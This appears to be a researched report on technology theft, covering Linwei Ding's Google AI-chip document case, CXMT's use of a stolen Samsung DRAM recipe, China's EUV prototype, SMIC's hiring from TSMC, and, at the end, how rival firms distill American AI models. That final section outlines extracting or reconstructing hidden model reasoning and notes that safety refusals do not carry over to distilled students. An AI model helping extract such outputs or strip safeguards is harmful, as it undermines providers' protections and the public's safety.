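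News reports give very different figures for what he took, mostly because they count different things. The Department of Justice counted more than 500 files of confidential information when it first charged him in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in February 2025. At trial the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 "files", which are almost certainly these pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, contained trade secrets. They put the secret material at 2,425 pages, which explains the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

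The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories, and a recipient would have needed quite different things to use them.

| What the documents described | What a recipient would need |
|---|---|
| The internal workings of Google's TPU chips (category 1) and the design and performance of TPU machines and systems (2) | A chip-design team and a factory that can make a comparable chip |
| Software that manages TPUs and shares work among them (3) | TPUs, or a similar chip and engineers to adapt the software design |
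| Google's GPU machines and systems (4) and the software that coordinates them (5) | Thousands of Nvidia GPUs and programmers to write the software |
| The custom chip component in Google's SmartNIC network card (6) and the card's networking software (7) | A chip-design team, a factory, and machines built to take such a card |

Nearly everything on the list is a specification or a design document. The indictment does not mention source code or the layout files a factory uses to make a chip, so a recipient would still have had to write the programs and design the circuits. But some of the information was very new. The first indictment included specifications for the sixth version of the TPU, which Google did not announce until May 2024, a year after Ding's uploads ended.

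### Rongshu and Zhisuan

In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and stock. He accepted without telling Google. In August, Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Google's intranet and asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. That is roughly right as a matter of law, but Ding still worked at Google and already had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

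Ding spent the winter in China, where he and Yuan drew up a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They sought to raise $5 million to $8 million. In April 2023 they pitched three well-known venture capital firms, and none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical details. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a use for the files.

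Ding left Rongshu that month to run his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell a cluster manager for AI supercomputers. He applied to MiraclePlus, a prominent Chinese start-up incubator. When it asked for a demonstration, he sent a video that prosecutors said showed Google's technology. He also named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference. According to prosecutors, he created the vice-president's supposed email address himself and installed voice-changing software on his laptop the day before the vice-president was due to take a call.

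By November 2023 Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Ding told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of accelerators. A Zhisuan document said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a research institute of China Mobile. In December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, promising to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. Such programmes offer money and facilities to people who bring expertise from abroad.

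There is no public evidence that Zhisuan had a working product. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that it developed a software platform for training AI models, but the indictment describes only a proposal to develop one. Ding's lawyers described Zhisuan as defunct at his sentencing. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, although he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023.

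### What the documents were worth

To convict, the jury had to find that the documents had economic value because they were secret. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to show that the technology was not public and extremely valuable, according to the trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Priedeman argued that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to develop.

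The defence replied that Google had not treated the material as secret. More than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, and some had no confidentiality notice, though Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". Some of the information was already in Google's patents. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. The defence's technical expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate even parts of the system, and thought they had minimal value to competitors.

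The jury took about three hours to convict on every count. Jurors could have agreed with Novak about replication and still convicted, because a document can qualify as a trade secret if it saves a rival a few months of experiments. The experts were largely answering different questions, since knowing which designs Google chose is useful to a company already building something similar, even if it could never rebuild Google's system from the documents.

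Zhisuan had three employees, little money and no known access to a large cluster of accelerators. Ding had years of experience with the software, which supplied some of the tacit knowledge, but he could not design chips, run a network and write a cluster manager on his own. ByteDance would have been a far more capable recipient. The engineers who built its training software could have understood Google's GPU documents immediately, but they would have known much of the content already. Huawei may have had more to learn, since it designs its own accelerators and has to connect thousands of them without Nvidia's equipment, the problem Google solved for its TPUs.

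Even a small improvement would have been valuable to companies like these. If the documents had helped one of them raise the utilisation of 10,000 accelerators from 40% to 44%, the gain would have been equivalent to adding 1,000 accelerators, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. Nobody has shown that the documents would have had such an effect. But it is hard to accept that they were of "minimal value", as Novak put it, to every possible recipient, particularly those on the unreleased chip.

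### What Ding intended, and when

The seven counts of economic espionage depended on whether Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. His lawyers asked the federal judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss these counts before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had disclosed nothing. Chhabria refused. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he held that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit may be strategic or reputational. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity the state was offering.

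At trial, prosecutors relied on the talent application, a presentation that cited Chinese government policy on AI, and a memo about selling services to state bodies. They also argued that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working on custom AI chips. On 29 January 2026, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

The charges covered uploads that ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about state customers came from September to December of that year. At a hearing in June, Chhabria told prosecutors that he could not infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in September or October.

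Casey Boome, another prosecutor, replied that a reasonable jury could infer from Ding's later actions that he might have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. The government also argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was unquestionably courting the state. Chhabria did not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen could be a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. He added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

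On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and that nothing indicated a plan to give the secrets to anyone in government (order quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). At most, by the autumn of 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Adams and Brown, two defence lawyers, observe that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof of such intent (*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, 2026).

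Chhabria's reading fits what Ding was doing in April 2023, when he and Yuan were pitching private venture funds. The government's best argument is that juries routinely infer earlier plans from later conduct, and this jury heard all the evidence. The Justice Department has appealed. If it wins, the appeals court can restore the verdict without a new trial, because the acquittal came after the jury had convicted Ding. Even on the government's account, Ding was an entrepreneur who hoped to sell to state bodies, and no Chinese agency had sent him to Google.

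On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", as Mint reported, and thought a sentence without prison would be hard to justify. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

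The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus on 19 October. It used a 2022 law on trade-secret theft that requires a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or economic stability, according to Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024). Officials therefore did not need to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but according to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

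### Other insiders

Engineers also steal for American employers. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving, and later joined Uber. The judge who sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020 called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him the following January. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. A company that receives secrets this way already has the chips, staff and money to use them, so a purely commercial theft may transfer more capability than one intended for a start-up in Shanghai.

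Prison sentences are a poor guide to what the recipient of stolen secrets gained. Peter Kim, a former engineer at the network-chip maker Broadcom, got eight months after consulting stolen secrets while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Ding got a longer sentence, though nobody is known to have used his files. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology that detects missile launches, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

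None of these men is known to have started out as a foreign agent, but intelligence services look for insiders. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure counts approaches, not successful thefts, and covers many fields besides AI.

### The cases that never reach a court

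Google almost failed to catch Ding. Its systems were meant to raise an alarm if an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but they didn't when an intern swiped Ding's badge in California while Ding was in Beijing. In early December 2023 the security team noticed 66 files that he had uploaded to a second account. Ding told an investigator that he was not planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator then closed the case. Google found the earlier uploads only after an outsider told it about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket.

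A theft reaches court only if the company notices and reports it and prosecutors bring charges. Suppose companies notice a quarter of insider thefts and report half of those, and prosecutors charge half of the ones reported. One theft in 16 would then lead to a case. If the shares were instead a half, four-fifths and four-fifths, about one in three would. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of these steps, so the known cases set a minimum for the amount of theft but are of very little use for estimating the total.

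Prosecutors' choices also affect which countries appear in the record. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, Law360 reported. Such choices may have inflated China's 80% share of the cases that Kao and Tadepalli compiled. If only half of all thefts benefited China, but the authorities were four times as likely to pursue and publicise those as the rest, China's share of the recorded cases would still be 80%. There is no evidence that the bias is that large, but a smaller one would also distort the count.

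Other thefts go uncharged because economic espionage is hard to prove. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, mid-trial, 15 years after the case began. The lawyer David Ryan called this highly unusual because officials vet such cases heavily at every stage (Munger, Tolles & Olson, *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal*, 2026). In *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the law firm Sidley says criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result, and also points companies towards civil suits and trade measures.

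Thieves who end up in court are probably less careful than those who don't. An engineer who took the same documents to a large Chinese chip designer, said nothing in public and never returned to California might not appear in any court record. His new employer would have the staff and equipment to use the documents, and outsiders would struggle to tell the results from its own research.

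## Stolen process recipes, hired engineers and copied machines in chipmaking

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips, had most of what Linwei Ding's start-up lacked. A city government paid for most of its first factory, foreign toolmakers sold it equipment, and it hired engineers who had already made the same product at Samsung. South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees of helping CXMT use a stolen process recipe, and the trials show in unusual detail how a capable company uses such a recipe.

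CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. A company must master advanced DRAM before it can stack the chips into HBM. US export controls cover HBM2E and anything better, so Chinese accelerator designers depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts and CXMT. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) think the shortage could be worse than CXMT's slow progress alone would suggest, because the leading makers have little to spare.

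### What a memory recipe contains

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. To build billions of these pairs, a factory repeats a few operations hundreds of times: it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern with light, etches away part of the film, implants impurities, cleans the wafer and heats it. Samsung's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM lists about 600 such steps in order. For each step, it gives the operating conditions and the maker and model of the equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft*. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* reports that the conditions include gas-flow ratios, reactor pressures and settings for the light-sensitive coating.

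Without a recipe, engineers must find these settings by experiment, which is slow because a mistake at step 80 may show up only when someone tests the finished chip. Suppose a wafer takes three months to pass through the factory, so a team completes four rounds a year. If the team needs 16 rounds to reach a usable yield, development takes four years, but it would take two if starting from a rival's settings cut the number of rounds to eight. Real teams save time by testing groups of steps separately and trying many variants at once, but they still benefit from knowing which settings to try first. With the recipe, they also know which machines to order before they have made any chips.

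A recipe usually leaves out the chip's design. CNews' *Дерзкий китайский новичок, покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии* (2026) lists the missing items: the masks that carry the circuit patterns, the layout, the design rules, the dimensions of the memory cells, and the process window, which is how far each setting can drift before chips start to fail. Engineers can measure some of these by cutting up a Samsung chip, but not the process window, because a finished chip doesn't show how far a setting could have moved. The settings also suit particular machines, so a factory with a different model of etcher has to find new ones.

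The "18 nanometres" is the width of the finest lines. The many reports that CXMT took Samsung's "10-nanometre" technology concern the same process; the industry's "10-nanometre class" covers everything from 10 to 19 nanometres.

### The Samsung recipe at CXMT

The chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, the year Samsung became the first company to sell 18-nanometre DRAM. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on the process. Prosecutors say CXMT's head of development led a plan called Project Hefei from about August 2016. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the plan was to obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development by July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The article's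 headline attributes these claims to a court, but they come from the prosecution.

CXMT's engineers first tried to write an 18-nanometre recipe from memory, but the result was far from complete, according to a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who oversaw CXMT's investment in equipment. Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's process, then joined the company. Investigators found that in September 2016 Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of notes, which monitoring software could not detect. After Park joined, CXMT's 615-step recipe came together quickly, and the order of the steps barely changed afterwards, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*.

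With 600 steps on 12 pages, most steps can have had little more than a line each, so Park and his colleagues must have filled in a good deal from experience or other sources. Investigators searching a server in 2022 found a PowerPoint file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors also say that CXMT obtained SK Hynix's technology from one of SK Hynix's suppliers, allegedly in return for large equipment orders.

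Press reports often confuse the defendants, partly because courts sentenced two of them on consecutive days in April 2026.

| Person | Role at CXMT | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, former Samsung department head | Led the first development team | Seven years in February 2025, cut to six on appeal; six years and four months, with a fine of 200 million won, on 23 April 2026 after a retrial |
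| Jeon, former Samsung manager | Oversaw investment in equipment | Seven years on 22 April 2026, cut to five on appeal in October |
| Park, former Samsung process engineer | Allegedly brought the recipe | At large, with an Interpol Red Notice |
| Yang, former Samsung executive | Led the second development team | On trial |

Some reports, including Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*, say that Jeon copied out the recipe, but the findings described in the same newspaper's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* attribute the copying to Park. The Supreme Court sent Kim's case back for retrial, ruling that the lower court should have judged the acquisition, use and disclosure of the secrets separately, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*.

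CXMT offered the engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax. Jeon received about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) over six years, and some recruits were reportedly guaranteed up to 3 billion. Paying 20 people 3 billion won each would total 60 billion, less than 4% of what Samsung spent on the process. Industry officials say Chinese chipmakers pushed out many of their Korean recruits within three or four years, once the factories were running.

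### Who decided to take it

Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial and confessed on appeal. He testified that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had planned from the start to build the company's DRAM on Samsung's recipe. He said CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded and did not intend to do its own research, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. He also told investigators that David Wang, then chief executive, ordered Korean staff in late 2016 to hand over Samsung's recipes and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and some Koreans joined CXMT through a fertiliser company it had set up.

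Jeon had something to gain from this testimony. The appeal court reduced his sentence partly because he had testified in a related case, and blaming the executives made his own part look smaller. He also worked on equipment, not chip development. He said he was "100 percent sure" that the recipe was Samsung's because in 2018 CXMT had ordered all the equipment for its target capacity at once, for 1.5 trillion won, and no company would do that with a recipe it did not trust. This inference is reasonable but indirect. Still, the first court convicted him on other people's statements and technical documents while he was denying everything.

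Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had brought the recipe in illegally, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience. Some of them may not have known, since a team can use a colleague's numbers without asking where they came from. But the second claim is harder to believe if the first attempt to work from memory went as badly as Jeon says.

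Jeon also testified that the Chinese government would not invest unless CXMT could reach 18 nanometres. By this account, the executives chose how to meet the officials' demand. South Korean law punishes leaking "national core technology" abroad even if the beneficiary is a private company, so prosecutors did not have to prove, as American prosecutors did in Ding's case, that the defendants meant to benefit the Chinese state.

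CXMT declined to comment when Heekyong Yang of Reuters reported in December 2025 that prosecutors had indicted ten people. It also did not immediately respond to questions about Kim's retrial, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. Its leaders have publicly given a different account of its origins, saying the technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

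### How much time the recipe saved

An experienced company needs three to five years to develop a new DRAM process and reach an acceptable yield, and a newcomer needs longer, according to *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026). Project Hefei's plan allowed 23 months from obtaining the recipe to starting production. If that was realistic, the recipe and the engineers who came with it would have saved one to three years, and perhaps more for a newcomer.

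The plan was not realistic. CXMT began mass-producing its first DDR4 memory, a standard type of DRAM, in 2019 with a 22-nanometre process. It did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, nearly seven years after Park copied his notes. An experienced company would need less time to develop a process from nothing. A missing recipe can't have been the main cause of that delay. CXMT had to adjust the process to its own machines, design its chips, train its staff and raise its yield. American export controls can explain only the end of the delay, because they did not restrict equipment for 18-nanometre DRAM until October 2022.

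But the recipe may have helped with the earlier product too. If Jeon is right that CXMT relied on it when ordering equipment in 2018, it influenced the factory that made the DDR4 chips. CXMT reached mass production three years after it was founded, which was very quick for a newcomer. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT mass-produced memory comparable to Samsung's two years earlier than expected, but didn't say who expected it later. A saving of one to three years fits these facts best. It could have been larger, since nobody knows how long CXMT would have needed on its own, but the dates don't suggest that CXMT skipped the whole of Samsung's five years.

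Wang and colleagues give Qimonda much more of the credit. CXMT's leaders have said that they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda patents in 2019. Qimonda's most useful idea was the buried wordline, which places each transistor's control electrode in a trench instead of on the surface. This makes the memory cell smaller and reduces leakage. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, joined CXMT as a consultant and could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep. Other senior staff came from American companies.

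The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Qimonda's documents described a cell design, which a recipe leaves out, but the technology CXMT inherited was for 46 nanometres. To reach 18 nanometres, CXMT needed hundreds of new manufacturing settings, which Samsung's recipe contained. In *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology*, Son, Lee and Kim (2026) rightly separate buying patents and hiring people from taking secrets. CXMT apparently did all three, but there is not enough public evidence to determine exactly what each contributed.

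CXMT also needed a lot of money, and Hefei's state investors provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. By the end of 2025 the company had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. At the same exchange rate that is more than $5 billion, over four times what Samsung spent developing the process. Ordinary investors would not have waited so long for a return, even with a good recipe.

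The case of Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, shows how much depended on equipment. The state-owned company, which also started in 2016, was developing DRAM with the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. An employee who left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC had downloaded about 900 confidential files. UMC admitted trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, while an American court acquitted Jinhua. The acquittal did little for Jinhua's business, because the US government had cut it off from American equipment in October 2018 and it never became a major producer. CXMT, by contrast, could keep buying that equipment for another four years.

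South Korean prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.7 billion) in sales in 2024 alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. This looks too high, because CXMT's entire revenue that year was about $3.3 billion, and some of its sales would have happened without the theft or came at the expense of other companies. A new competitor can also reduce Samsung's revenue by lowering prices, but prosecutors based their estimate on changes in market share.

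### From ordinary memory to HBM

Prosecutors say that the stolen technology laid the groundwork for CXMT's HBM. This is true in the sense that CXMT had to learn to make good DRAM before it could make HBM. But the Samsung recipe was for an older process, and HBM adds problems that a DRAM recipe does not address. 박's *中 CXMT, HBM3 샘플공급 개시…“韓과 메모리 기술격차 2~3년으로 좁혀져* reports that CXMT began sending HBM3 samples to Huawei in late 2025. CXMT makes them with a 16-nanometre process, which it reached by skipping the 17-nanometre generation.

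By June 2026, CXMT was still struggling to produce HBM3 reliably. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of its DRAM chips pass testing and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable. Chips can crack, warp or fail to bond during stacking. If each of the eight layers carries the same risk, a 70% yield means that each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of the 12-layer stacks that newer accelerators increasingly use would survive assembly.

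CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer, and in 2026 it was also more profitable. At the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to use nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, partly because they think the government will push the company to make more.

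CXMT's progress since 2023 is hard to attribute to the stolen recipe. It reached 18 nanometres about seven years after Samsung, but by July 2026 industry officials put it three to four years behind the Korean makers, according to The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). SBS's *중국 창신메모리 "4F² 기반 6세대 D램 시제품 검증…점진적 양산"* reports that CXMT spent 11 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, more than Samsung spent on the whole 18-nanometre process. In October CXMT said it had validated engineering samples of a new type of DRAM called 4F². Each cell takes up a third less area than in the usual design at the same line width, so 50% more cells fit on the chip. CXMT says it is the first company to reach this stage. If so, it had no finished Samsung product to copy, although its engineers may still be using what they learned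 from the old recipe.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

CXMT's next DRAM process can do without EUV lithography, as Micron's equivalent did, but each later generation of DRAM will be harder to make without it, as will each new generation of accelerators. China has therefore tried to copy EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. According to two people with knowledge of the project, the prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light but has not made a working chip.

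An ASML machine makes extreme ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of molten tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors that the German firm Zeiss takes months to make. Reuters' sources said that the Chinese prototype is far larger and cruder than ASML's machines, and lags behind mainly because the researchers cannot get comparable optics.

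ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the team probably had no complete one to take apart. It relied on former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired and born in China. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. It reportedly also used restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

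About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each person's desk. This is a practical way to rebuild tacit knowledge, and the recordings let others study what the graduates did.

The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and didn't get to commercial chips until 2019. A follower should be quicker because it knows that the method works and which designs ASML chose. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, said the project was "no doubt" technically feasible and that only the timing was uncertain. But a factory needs much more than a few working chips. A commercial machine has to expose wafers quickly, for months, with very few faults.

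According to Asia Times, Chinese media put the output of a light source developed at Harbin Institute of Technology at about 100 watts, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's. Other things being equal, each exposure would take about six times as long. It is not clear whether the Shenzhen machine uses the Harbin source. Even if China meets the 2028 target, it will be nine years behind ASML's customers in making chips this way.

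Hiring retired engineers and dismantling second-hand machines are generally lawful. But an engineer who passes on ASML's confidential specifications breaks a contract and may be committing trade-secret theft. Buying restricted parts through front companies can break the exporting country's law even if the parts contain no secrets. The project gave recruits identity cards in false names, but this may have been to hide the project itself rather than any lawbreaking. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against any former employee involved.

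ASML has been a victim of theft before. It won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing. It disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had taken proprietary data, though it did not think the loss was material. There is no public evidence that either case contributed to the Shenzhen machine.

Some of the Chinese work also differs from ASML's design. Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, returned to China in 2021 and leads a team that uses solid-state lasers instead of ASML's carbon-dioxide lasers. China already has a strong solid-state laser industry, and using these lasers avoids some patents. His team has converted 3.42% of the laser energy into usable light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. Asia Times found no public evidence that he works on the Shenzhen machine.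 His research clearly draws on his years at ASML, but he has published the results, and nobody has shown that they contain stolen secrets.

The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, said the Reuters report reflected Western anxiety and relied on unnamed sources, but it did not deny that the laboratory existed.

### TSMC's secrets and SMIC's engineers

The best-known recent theft from TSMC apparently did not benefit China. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. Prosecutors said he got the information from former colleagues to help his new employer improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders. Tokyo Electron could use such details because it already made etching machines, but a 2-nanometre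 recipe would have been much harder for SMIC to use because it has no EUV machines.

SMIC has gained more from the people it hired. TSMC sued it in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some to bring secrets. In 2005, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million. After a jury found against it in 2009, it agreed to pay another $200 million and hand over shares.

In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, who had been a senior research manager at TSMC and then at Samsung. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, without EUV machines. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he did not act on, Liang wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology in about three years, when this would normally take ten or more. The dates of SMIC's products broadly support his claim, although he had every reason to praise his own work.

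Analysts at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, thought the process used to make SMIC's 7-nanometre chip looked like a close copy of TSMC's. The resemblance could come from stolen documents, but also from dismantling TSMC's chips, what Liang and his colleagues remembered, or using machines from the same suppliers. No court is publicly known to have found that Liang brought TSMC's documents to SMIC.

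## Training a model on a rival's answers

A company can learn from an American AI model by asking it questions, saving the answers and training its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. It can start with just an account, whereas CXMT needed a factory before it could use Samsung's recipe. The American company's servers send out only the kind of text it sells to customers. In 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and claimed that the companies' own models depended on it.

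### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which dates from 2015, a small "student" model learns to reproduce all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to the possible next words. If the teacher puts 90% on one word and 6% on another, the student learns both numbers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give customers these probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text alone. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most people now use "distillation" to mean training on another model's text.

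A developer starts by assembling prompts, such as a large number of programming tasks if it wants a better coding model. Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts a typical set at around a million prompts and thinks that finding good ones is often the hardest part. If the student model is meant to become an agent, which carries out tasks by operating software, many of the prompts also need a working software environment where it can practise later.

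The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, and discards those that are wrong or badly written. The most valuable material is the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer, because it contains the method as well as the result. American companies mostly hide this reasoning, but distillers have found ways to extract or reconstruct some of it.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the training software shows the student a prompt and adjusts its weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable. The student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its methods, and Lambert says this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

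The last stage, reinforcement learning, runs on the developer's own machines. The student attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and the training reinforces whatever led to a correct result. A rival's answers cannot replace these attempts, because the method works by changing how likely the student is to repeat its own. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute in this stage.

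An American model can still help with secondary parts of this process. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean training data, write new problems and grade the student model's attempts when no simple test exists.

Distillation gives the student some of the teacher's skill at the kinds of task the developer asked about. The developer gets samples of the teacher's work but learns nothing directly about its weights, code or internal structure, or about the experiments that failed during its development. Linwei Ding, by contrast, took designs from Google but lacked the means to build anything from them. Safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, are also unlikely to carry over to the student, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

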